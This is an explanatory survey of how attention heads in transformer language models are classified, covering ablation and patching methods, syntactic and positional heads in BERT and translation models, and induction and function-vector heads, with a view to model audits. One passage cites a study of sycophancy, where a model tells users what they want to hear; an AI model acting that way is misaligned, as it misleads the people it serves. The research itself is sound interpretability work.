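# Classifying attention heads: how head types are defined, how stable they are across models, and whether a shared catalogue could support audits

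## What an attention head does and what it means to give it a type

An attention head is one of several small units that run in parallel inside each layer of a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. Heads are the only parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still study, has 144 heads, and Llama-3-8B has 1,024. Researchers have found heads that seem to do a recognisable job, and have named the jobs. An "induction head", for example, continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A head type is a functional category of this kind. If the same types appeared in every model, and if people could reliably tell which heads belong to them, a shared catalogue might help auditors understand an unfamiliar model. Both conditions are hard to check, partly because of how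 heads work.

### Inside one head

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position, first through its attention heads and then through a feed-forward network, the MLP. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts it into one score, or logit, for every possible next token.

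Textbooks usually describe the heads of a layer as a single block with a shared output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that one can cut this matrix into a slice per head, so that each head computes its result independently and adds it to the stream. Most later work on head types rests on that rewriting. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with $x_i$ for the residual vector at position $i$, a head computes

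$$a_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

The first formula gives the attention weights, which are how much position $i$ reads from each position $j$ up to and including itself. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights at each position are positive and add up to 1. The constant $d_h$ is the size of the head. The QK matrix ($W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$, the product of the head's "query" and "key" weights) determines where the head reads from. The OV matrix ($W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, the product of its "value" and "output" weights) determines what it writes, given what it reads.

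In an invented example, a head reads the four tokens *start*, *the*, *dog*, *barks*, where *start* is the marker that many models put at the beginning of a text. The QK scores, after division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, are 3 for the start marker from every position, 5 for *dog* when the reading token is *barks*, and 0 otherwise. The OV matrix writes into two free coordinates of the stream, the first of which stands for "the subject is an animal". It turns *dog* into (2, 0), *the* and *barks* into (0, 1), and the start marker into (0, 0). In the last row, where *barks* is the reading token, the exponentials of the scores are $e^3 \approx 20.1$, 1, $e^5 \approx 148.4$ and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 170.5, gives the weights.

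| Reading token | *start* | *the* | *dog* | *barks* | What the head writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | 1 | – | – | – | (0, 0) |
| *the* | 0.953 | 0.047 | – | – | (0, 0.05) |
| *dog* | 0.909 | 0.045 | 0.045 | – | (0.09, 0.05) |
| *barks* | 0.118 | 0.006 | 0.870 | 0.006 | (1.74, 0.01) |

The middle columns show the head's attention pattern on this text. At *barks*, the head attends to the subject and writes a large number into the "animal" coordinate. At *dog*, it places 91% of its attention on the start marker and writes almost nothing, because the OV matrix maps that marker to zero.

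This second mode is an attention sink. The weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing to add must still attend somewhere, and it can avoid changing the output by attending to a token that contributes nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a real head in Gemma 7B that behaves like the invented one. It attends sharply to a preceding apostrophe when there is one, and otherwise to the start marker, whose value vector is the smallest. The paper also reports that on a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of all attention goes to that marker. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that for a simple task of this shape (average the earlier tokens when a trigger appears, otherwise output zero), a one-layer softmax model can get its error close to zero only by putting nearly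 all its attention on the first token wherever there is no trigger. If ReLU replaces the softmax, the weights no longer need to add up to 1, and a model can solve the task without a sink. Sinks complicate classification because most of what one sees in an attention pattern may come from heads that are contributing almost nothing.

### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest way to define a head's type is by where it attends. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for instance, averages each head's attention to the preceding token, to the first token and to the previous occurrence of the current token, and assigns roles from these averages. But a head with a striking attention pattern may have little effect on the model's output. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), compared attention with and without prompts that induce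 sycophancy. Attention shifted most in head 12 of layer 26 (L26H12), yet removing that head barely changed the output. Its attention had shifted because of information already in the residual stream.

A second kind of evidence comes from the weights alone. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the path from an input token through a head's OV matrix to the output logits. The resulting matrix shows how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every possible output token. If the head copies, tokens should raise their own logits, and the matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues. In a one-layer model, 10 of 12 heads met this test. They consider this strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy. The matrix also describes only what a head would do if it attended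 to a token, so it gives little information about when the head copies.

Third, one can measure what a head adds directly to the output on a given text. Setting aside a normalisation step, the logits are a linear function of the final residual stream, which is a sum that includes each head's output. Multiplying one head's output by the unembedding matrix therefore gives its direct contribution to each candidate token's logit. This method can miss an early head whose output is used only by a later head, because the early head's direct contribution will look like noise.

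The fourth kind is intervention, which means removing or replacing the head's output and checking what the model then fails to do. Only intervention tests whether the model depends on the head, and it takes more care than it seems to.

### Ablation, patching and controls

Ablating a head means overwriting its output. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is an arbitrary value and may put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Mean ablation inserts the head's average output over some set of texts, and resample ablation inserts its output on another text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these two methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen texts and keep whatever is constant, such as the fact that they are all in English. Different methods can still give similar results. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability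 Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation.

Activation patching is a more targeted version. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved value, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The experiment can only detect components that handle the difference between the two prompts. It will not detect a head that tracks the language of the sentence, because both prompts are in English.

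The direction of patching also affects what the test shows. Inserting activations from an altered prompt into a normal run ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary, while inserting normal activations into an altered run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient. If a behaviour needs two heads at once, noising finds both, but denoising either one alone has no effect. If either head is enough, denoising finds both, but noising either one alone has no effect. This second case occurs in practice because some models contain backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a head's measured effect can be a fraction of its normal contribution.

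Even a clear drop needs a comparison, because removing any head does some damage. The usual comparison is a matched-random control, which ablates the same number of randomly chosen other heads in each layer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used one for "receiver heads", which focus on a few earlier sentences in a model's reasoning. Receiver heads sit mostly in late layers, so without matching by layer, any difference might come from the layers rather than the heads' type. But with 512 heads removed, some late layers had too few other heads left, and the two sets had to overlap.

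A single random draw of heads is not enough for a baseline. In the Llama experiment above, removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, recommends random baselines that are matched in depth and drawn many times.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how much these details can matter. The task was a small copying exercise for GPT-2 small: four words, then the first three again, and the model must supply the fourth. Huang picked the five heads with the largest ablation effects on one half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average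 was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws came near the chosen five. (These are averages of single-head effects; Huang did not remove five heads together.)

Copying depends on the five heads, but they may not be specialized for it. Huang also ablated them on addition problems and tested whether the damage to copying exceeded the damage to arithmetic by more than it does for random heads. The evidence for this was weak ($p = 0.078$), and weaker still in a larger run ($p = 0.274$). Three of the five are in layer 0, the first layer, where there is no earlier head to build on, whereas Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. At least some of the five probably do general early processing that copying needs. Ablation finds heads that a task depends on, whether or not they are specialized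 for it.

Huang also warns about the choice of metric and about errors in ablation code. Accuracy couldn't show the effect of ablation on the addition problems because the model got 0% right before any ablation, but the log-probability of the right answer could still fall. Huang also audited existing code that, instead of ablating heads, zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the output matrix had mixed all the heads together. The code's ranking of heads was uncorrelated with the correct one ($r = 0.057$), and the two rankings had no heads in common in their top fives.

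### From a score to a label

All of these methods give each head a number, and researchers must then decide which heads get the name, for example by setting a threshold. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if its average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3, but acknowledges that there is no principled way to find the best threshold. On ordinary text, 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL and 99% of those in LLaMA3-8B pass. When the input is a single repeated token, the LLaMA3-8B figure drops to zero and the GPT2-XL figure only to 62%. The label therefore describes a head's behavior on a particular set of inputs, which is why *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* computes its roles on its own task's texts.

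The other option is to label heads by rank. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) labels the top 3% of heads by each of its two scores. It reports the same conclusions at every cut-off from 1% to 10%, with heads further down the list still adding to the effect. This supports the conclusions, but it suggests that heads' contributions decline gradually, with no natural cut-off for membership in a type. Ranking also labels the same share of heads in every model, including one in which no head does the job.

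### Types and instances

"Models of this kind contain induction heads" is a claim about a type, while "L5H1 in this model is an induction head" is a claim about an instance. Evidence for the first is often weak evidence for the second. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) reused a published list of three "duplicate token heads" in GPT-2 small (L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0), which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. When they recomputed the scores, L0H5 scored highest, and they replaced L0H10 with it. The model still had duplicate token heads, but one of the three listed instances had changed even though the weights were the same. This would not matter to an audit that only needs to know whether a model has such heads, but it would matter to one that monitors or edits L0H10.

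A head's number in one model also doesn't identify a matching head in another. An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, so their order doesn't matter. Li and Shen (2026) show in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that a layer computes exactly the same function if its heads are shuffled, as long as each head's query, key, value and output weights move together. (In models where groups of heads share keys and values, the shuffling has to respect the groups.) Which head ends up as number 13 depends on the random numbers at the start of training. Layers run one after another, so their order does matter, but layer 30 of one model need not correspond to layer 30 of another.

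In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For each head, they computed an attention-based signal that researchers use to detect hallucinations. At layer 30, head 13 (L30H13), the signal was near its maximum in Llama and absent in Mistral. Across all 1,024 matched positions, its correlation between the two models was 0.04.

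A head's QK and OV matrices together identify it. In *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved that, under conditions that trained models should normally meet, two attention layers of the same shape compute the same function only if their heads can be paired so that the QK and OV products agree. The separate query and key weights can still differ, because one can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the key weights. Li and Shen therefore match heads between two models by comparing the products, after rotating one model's residual stream into the other's coordinates. This finds the best available match for each head, which may still be poor.

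Anyone who proposes a head type therefore has to answer several questions. What is the criterion, and is it exact enough for someone else to apply? How many of a model's heads does it cover, and what happens to the rest? Does a second test or a second set of texts pick out the same heads in the same model? Does the type reappear when someone retrains the model from another seed (the random starting point of training) or builds one with a different architecture?

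## Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads in translation models and BERT

The first systematic classifications of attention heads appeared in 2019. They are now dated because they cover translation models and BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. The heads they describe can use words both before and after the current one, whereas heads in today's text-generating models cannot use later words. But these studies stated explicit criteria for head types, and some removed heads to test whether the model relied on the ones they had labelled.

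### Three roles for translation heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French. Such a model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. They studied the encoder's 48 heads (six layers of eight). They first ranked the heads with a method that traces the score of the predicted word back through the network and divides it among the components. Then they looked at the attention patterns of the top-ranked heads and defined three roles:

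- A **positional** head puts its largest attention weight on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this was always the previous or the next token.
- A **syntactic** head puts its largest weight on a word that stands in a particular grammatical relation to the current one, such as a verb's object. Its accuracy must be at least 10% higher than that of a baseline that always picks the most common relative position for that relation.
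- A **rare-word** head points to the least frequent token in the sentence. This role has no cut-off and no baseline.

Classifying a head as syntactic requires a baseline because grammatically related words are often adjacent. In "red car" the adjective comes right before its noun, so a head that always attends to the next word will find many adjective–noun pairs without responding to grammar. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that L4H11 agreed best with grammatical relations of all the heads in GPT-2 small, with 42% of its attention linking related words. But this head just attends to the previous token, and in their corpus a word has a 42% chance of being related to the word before it.

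The rare-word role belongs to a single head in the first layer, which the relevance method ranked far above the others in that layer. In the model that Voita and colleagues trained on film subtitles, this head pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. (They left out sentences whose tokens were all among the 500 most common.) In models trained on WMT, a standard collection of translated text, it pointed to one of the two rarest in more than half of cases. All four models they examined had such a head, though the models differed in target language or training text. This is decent evidence that the type recurs in translation encoders, but without a baseline it is hard to say how strict the label is.

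### Pruning as evidence

Voita and colleagues pruned the model to find out whether the remaining heads also did something important. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. The gates settled near 0 or 1, so the model either kept or lost each head. The rest of the encoder could adjust during this training, but they froze the decoder so that it could not take over the encoder's functions.

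On the WMT data, a model with 10 of its 48 encoder heads stayed within 0.15 points of the full model's BLEU score of about 30. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. On subtitles, a model with four heads stayed within 0.25 points. Heads with an identified role were usually the last to be removed, and a subtitle model with 17 heads left still had every role.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without any further training. Removing the 96 encoder heads of their English–French model one at a time changed BLEU significantly in only eight cases, and in four of those the score rose. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads together, and 40% of BERT's, before performance suffered noticeably, after which it fell sharply. Voita and colleagues could prune more than half of all encoder and decoder heads with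 a loss of at most 0.25 BLEU.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) offers an explanation for why such experiments lead to different views of interpretable heads. It distinguishes a head's importance when all other heads stay fixed from its importance when they can adapt. With the others fixed, researchers mostly found no strong link between importance and interpretability. When the others can adapt, the heads that remain tend to be interpretable, but they may no longer correspond to heads in the original model. Voita and colleagues saw signs of this when some positional heads also began to track grammatical relations as other heads were removed. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a small translation encoder needs these functions, but much weaker evidence about which head performs them in the full model.

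Pruning gave a less favourable result in BERT. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on nine language tasks with five random seeds each. They then removed the least important heads and MLPs for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. The heads that remained varied between seeds, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.15 to 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They should have been roughly the same each time if they held the linguistic knowledge that a task needs. Random selections of the same size mostly performed about as well as the components that remained, but the selections usually covered over half of the model, so they would have shared many of those components. Prasanna and colleagues point out that most heads had similarly low importance scores, so it hardly mattered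 which were removed first. The seeds changed only the fine-tuning, since every run started from the same pretrained BERT.

### Do BERT's heads track syntax?

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a simple classifier. For a given word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction, then compared these predictions with a hand-annotated corpus of newspaper text. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, used a different corpus to run a similar test on BERT-large and on RoBERTa, a variant with the same architecture but longer training.

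For each relation, the table gives the accuracy of the best head and then of the positional baseline, both in per cent. For the translation models, it shows the better of the two directions (for example, verb to object or object to verb).

| Relation | Voita and colleagues, WMT | Voita and colleagues, subtitles | Clark and colleagues, BERT-base | Htut and colleagues, BERT-large | Htut and colleagues, RoBERTa-large |
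|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and object | 78 / 41 | 84 / 46 | 86.8 / 40.0 | 86.4 / 40.5 | 69.3 / 40.5 |
| Verb and subject | 52 / 35 | 77 / 45 | 58.5 / 45.5 | 60.7 / 40.4 | 50.2 / 40.4 |
| Noun and adjective | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 | 75.6 / 68.3 | 84.0 / 78.7 | 79.3 / 78.7 |
| Verb and adverb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 | 48.8 / 40.2 | 62.6 / 57.6 | 58.5 / 57.6 |

Heads for objects beat the baseline by a wide margin everywhere. Picking the best of several hundred heads can't explain this, because when Htut and colleagues did the same with a BERT whose weights were random, the best head reached 12.9%. For adjectives and adverbs the margins are small, and whether a head gets the label can depend on the data and on how the 10% rule is read. With the same model design and pair of languages, the adjective head passes on WMT data, with an accuracy of 82% against a baseline of 72%, but fails on subtitles,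 with 81% against 80%. The adverb head, at 52% against 46%, fails if "10% higher" means ten percentage points but passes if it means a tenth more than the baseline.

The text also matters for subjects. Voita and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the jump from 52% to 77% comes from the greater variety of grammatical person in film dialogue. About 91% of subjects in the WMT data are in the third person, compared with 47% in subtitles, so identifying the subject would be more useful for translating subtitles.

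Grammatical information is spread over many heads, and labels for single heads capture only part of it. The best single head in BERT-base found the right parent word for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word. Clark and colleagues reached 77% with a small classifier trained on the attention of all heads and information about the words themselves.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) were more sceptical in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. They sorted attention maps (pictures of one head's attention on one input) into five classes by visual shape. "Vertical" maps show attention to BERT's delimiters, the special markers at the start of the input and after each text. "Diagonal" maps show attention to neighbouring tokens. A third class combines these two patterns, "block" maps show attention within one sentence, and "heterogeneous" maps are everything else.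 They labelled about 400 maps by hand and used them to train an image classifier, which reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.86. Only the heterogeneous maps seemed likely to contain linguistic structure beyond adjacency, and they made up 32% to 61% of maps, depending on the task. When the researchers searched for heads that link verbs to their subjects, the candidates had diagonal maps, so they could not tell whether these heads were tracking grammar or just adjacency.

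These visual classes also depend on which part of the attention weights is plotted. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated the classification with "effective attention", which leaves out the part of the weights that cannot affect the head's output. The share of vertical maps fell, and block and diagonal maps became more common.

Kovaleva and colleagues then looked for relations of meaning, such as the one between "agitated" and the person who is agitated, and excluded pairs less than two tokens apart. Two of the 144 heads stood out for these relations, but disabling either one, by making its attention uniform, did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks they tried. Disabling some other heads raised accuracy by up to 1.2 percentage points.

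Much of the disagreement is about what "tracking syntax" should mean. Clark and colleagues wanted to know what a model has learned, so they consider a head that finds grammatical objects important even if the model doesn't always use it for a given task. Kovaleva and colleagues have limited interest in a relation that no task depends on. Both positions are reasonable, but an auditor who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour needs the kind of evidence Kovaleva and colleagues asked for.

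Positional heads caused much less dispute. In BERT-base, Clark and colleagues found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that did so for the next token. This criterion is looser than the 90% rule and measures average attention weight rather than the location of the maximum, so the counts aren't comparable. But positional heads appear under each definition, and Ferrando and colleagues list examples from BERT, translation encoders and GPT-2. Later work identified previous-token heads as a component of induction circuits. Next-token heads have no counterpart in models where tokens can't attend to later positions.

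### Statistical tests instead of pictures

By 2021 researchers had several incompatible ways of assigning the same labels. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, proposed one score for all roles. For each role and each token, they define a "sieve", the set of tokens that a head with this role should attend to. For a local head this is everything within two positions, and for a syntactic head it is the grammatically related words. The score is

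$$\beta = \frac{\text{average attention weight on tokens in the sieve}}{\text{average attention weight on all tokens in the input}}.$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. Pande and colleagues assign a role to a head if its mean score over 1,000 inputs is significantly above 3 (one-sided test, 5% level). They test each role separately, so a head can receive several roles. The test also guards against a few extreme sentences pushing a plain average over the threshold.

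They applied this to a BERT-base model fine-tuned on four tasks. On average, 73.4% of heads qualified as delimiter heads and only 9.4% had no role. Of the syntactic heads, 70.9% were also local, ranging from 42.1% to 88.8% across tasks. They show the overlaps in a diagram but do not state how many heads had more than one label. When they divided the roles more finely into nine, one head in layer 7 had eight of them. Heads with many roles were most common in the middle layers for three of the four tasks. A catalogue that gives each head one type would misdescribe heads with several roles.

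The method makes labels comparable, but it is less strict than the older, less formal tests because it drops their positional baseline. To count as syntactic, a head now only has to beat evenly spread attention, so any head that attends to nearby words is likely to qualify. Across heads, the local and syntactic scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.85. Pande and colleagues attribute this overlap to related words tending to be close together.

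The share of attention a head needs to reach the threshold also depends on the length of the input. If the sieve contains two tokens, a head must put 30% of its attention on them to score 3 when the input has 20 tokens, but only 6% when the input has 100. This may be one reason so many heads count as delimiter heads.

Pande and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 because it was the first whole number above the average score of about 2.8, and they found it reassuring that only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95. But with 1,000 inputs, a test will give a clear answer for almost any threshold, as long as few heads have a mean very close to it. The clear answers are therefore evidence that the means were measured precisely, but not that heads fall into two natural groups, one with the role and one without.

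### Retrained BERTs

Nearly all the BERT results above come from one or two trained copies of each model. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues released 25 copies of BERT-base that differ only in random starting weights and the order of the training data. They named head pruning as an example of a study that others should repeat on several copies.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, came closest to testing the syntactic label. Following Clark and colleagues, they picked the best head in a model for each grammatical relation and measured how well these heads together recovered the grammar of a sentence. In three BERTs they trained themselves, this score rose abruptly at about the same point in training, and the five MultiBERTs with saved intermediate versions also showed an early jump. So the type seems to recur across seeds. But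 the method picks the best heads afresh in each model, so it can't show whether the same head, or even a closely similar one, has the role each time. Across all 25 finished models, the score did not correlate with performance on a grammar test or with the general quality of predictions.

Chen and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words, and these models failed to develop normal grammatical ability. They conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for learning grammar. But the nearest words also stopped receiving most of the attention in these models, so some of the damage could come from the loss of positional attention.

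Other work on MultiBERTs compares components without labelling them. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) found that parameters from a given layer in one copy tend to match parameters from the same layer in another. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) found strongly correlated heads in two copies, often under different head numbers, as expected given that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. One could match such heads and check whether they get the same label under a fixed criterion. None of these studies did that for the positional, syntactic or rare-word labels. The closest experiments used GPT-style models.

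## Induction heads and function-vector heads

Induction heads continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers have worked out how they do this from the weights of small models, so this type has a known mechanism as well as a test. Function-vector heads carry information about the task that the prompt demonstrates. They are the main alternative to induction heads as an explanation of how models learn from a prompt.

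### The mechanism

Suppose a model reads *jar fox ten jar*. The words are random, so only the earlier *jar* gives any hint about what comes next. In small models without MLPs, two heads in different layers complete the pattern:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at *fox* now also contains the information that *jar* came before it.
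2. At the second *jar*, the QK matrix of the induction head compares the current token with this "what came before" information at every earlier position. *Fox* matches, so the head attends to *fox*.
3. The head's OV matrix copies what it reads, which raises the logit of *fox*.

An attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions. Without the first step, the vector at *fox* would contain nothing about *jar*, so induction heads need at least two layers.

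GPT-2 seems to have another route to induction. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe evidence that an earlier head attends from the second *jar* back to the first and copies its position. The induction head then attends to the next position. The earlier head is a duplicate token head, so an auditor who tried to disable induction by removing previous-token heads might fail.

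### Prefix matching and copying

Weights are much harder to interpret in models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The tokens are random so that a head can't succeed by attending to words that would usually come next. The head must show both prefix matching (it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence) and copying (it raises the logit of the token it attends to).

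For a sequence of $n$ random tokens followed by the same $n$ tokens again, one can write the prefix-matching score as

$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{n+i,\,i+1}.$$

Position $n+i$ holds the second copy of token $i$, and position $i+1$ holds whatever came after the first copy. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use this version with $n = 50$ and average over 1,000 sequences. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 tokens four times and count attention to every earlier repeat. (Their appendix describes attention to the tokens that *preceded* the earlier copy, which contradicts their own explanation of the type. Later papers use the version above.)

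The copying score needs no repetition. For each token $t$ in a random sequence, let $\ell_t$ be the head's direct contribution to that token's logit and $\bar\ell$ the average contribution. The score is based on the attended token's share of the increases:

$$r = \frac{z_{\text{attended}}}{\sum_t z_t}, \qquad z_t = \max(0,\ \ell_t - \bar\ell).$$

Olsson and colleagues rescale this measure to run from −1, when the head raises only other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the attended token.

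A head can pass either test and fail the other. Here are three invented heads at the second *jar*:

| Head | Attends to | Raises the logit of | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | *fox* | *fox* | pass | pass |
| Translating head | *fox* | *renard* (French for fox) | pass | fail |
| Plain copying head | *jar* | *jar* | fail | pass |

The copying heads that Elhage and colleagues found in a one-layer model resemble the last row. Olsson and colleagues found a real example of the middle row in a 13-billion-parameter model, a head that helps translate between English, French and German. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. They still call it an induction head and suspect that later layers have to process its output before it affects the prediction.

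They could do so because they set no threshold. They describe the scores as a continuum with a clear group of heads at the top, though the separation is less sharp in their larger models. Some heads are easy to classify. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) lists induction scores of 0.93, 0.92 and 0.90 for L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10 in GPT-2, compared with 0.00 for several positional heads. Many later studies, including Yin and Steinhardt's, measure only prefix matching. The translating head clearly qualifies as an induction head by that criterion, but it is a doubtful case under the original two-part definition.

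### Across model sizes

Olsson and colleagues studied whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the ability to use what is already in the prompt. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They followed 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, through training.

In every standard model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the advantage at the 500th token grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed. An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

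This is good evidence that the type recurs across sizes. It is much weaker evidence about instances, because Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, and all models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. The heads' location also changed with size, from the last layer of the small attention-only models to mostly the first half of the 24-layer and 40-layer models.

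The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning to improve comes mainly from small models. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one, as a previous-token head would otherwise do. In-context learning then developed in one-layer models, and it developed earlier in two-layer models. They also ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, they thought the ablations only suggested that induction heads play a main role. They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models because it would have taken too much compute.

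For large models, their evidence is mostly timing and a few examples of heads that do something more abstract than copying. They acknowledge that other kinds of cooperating heads might form during the same period and account for more of the improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes the two-head circuit as sufficient in a small two-layer model and the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

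Even in small models, the standard description of induction heads is incomplete. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test on two-layer models in a comment published with the paper. His group replaced each head's real attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the damage from ablation this avoided. Perfect previous-token attention avoided 99% of the damage for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and the first token avoided about 65%, and also matching two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points. Even with that addition, the description misses about a quarter of what this well-understood head's attention contributes.

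Some theoretical work also suggests why induction heads should recur across models. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer on a minimal task stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head. If training is similarly constrained in ordinary models, separate runs should produce similar mechanisms. But GPT-2's second route suggests that training is less constrained in ordinary models than in the simplified one.

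### Heads that carry the task

People often use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean doing a task after seeing a few examples of it. Given *hot – cold, tall – short, early –*, a model should answer *late*. It can't produce this answer by copying an earlier token, because *late* isn't in the prompt.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for heads that carry the task itself. The method first averages a head's output over many intact prompts for one task. It then takes prompts whose example answers no longer match their questions, inserts the head's average output, and measures how far the right answer recovers:

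$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ h := \bar a^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the scrambled prompt, $y$ the right answer, and $\bar a^{\,t}$ the average output of head $h$ on task $t$. Averaging over prompts and tasks gives the head's function-vector (FV) score. A task's function vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' average outputs on that task. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without any useful examples.

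Researchers also choose how many heads to count as FV heads. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) calls this number an empirical value that tends to grow with the model's total number of heads. Researchers compute the FV score by intervening on the model, whereas prefix matching measures only attention.

### Which heads matter?

Yin and Steinhardt computed both scores in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and labelled the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven models the two lists had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%.

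The top 2% of a model with 1,024 heads is about 20 heads, so an overlap of 5 to 15% is only one to three heads. In the smallest model, which has 48 heads, each list contains a single head. The lists clearly differ, but the scores are related. In most of the models, the top FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high for FV. With a cut-off of 10% instead of 2%, many heads would have both labels.

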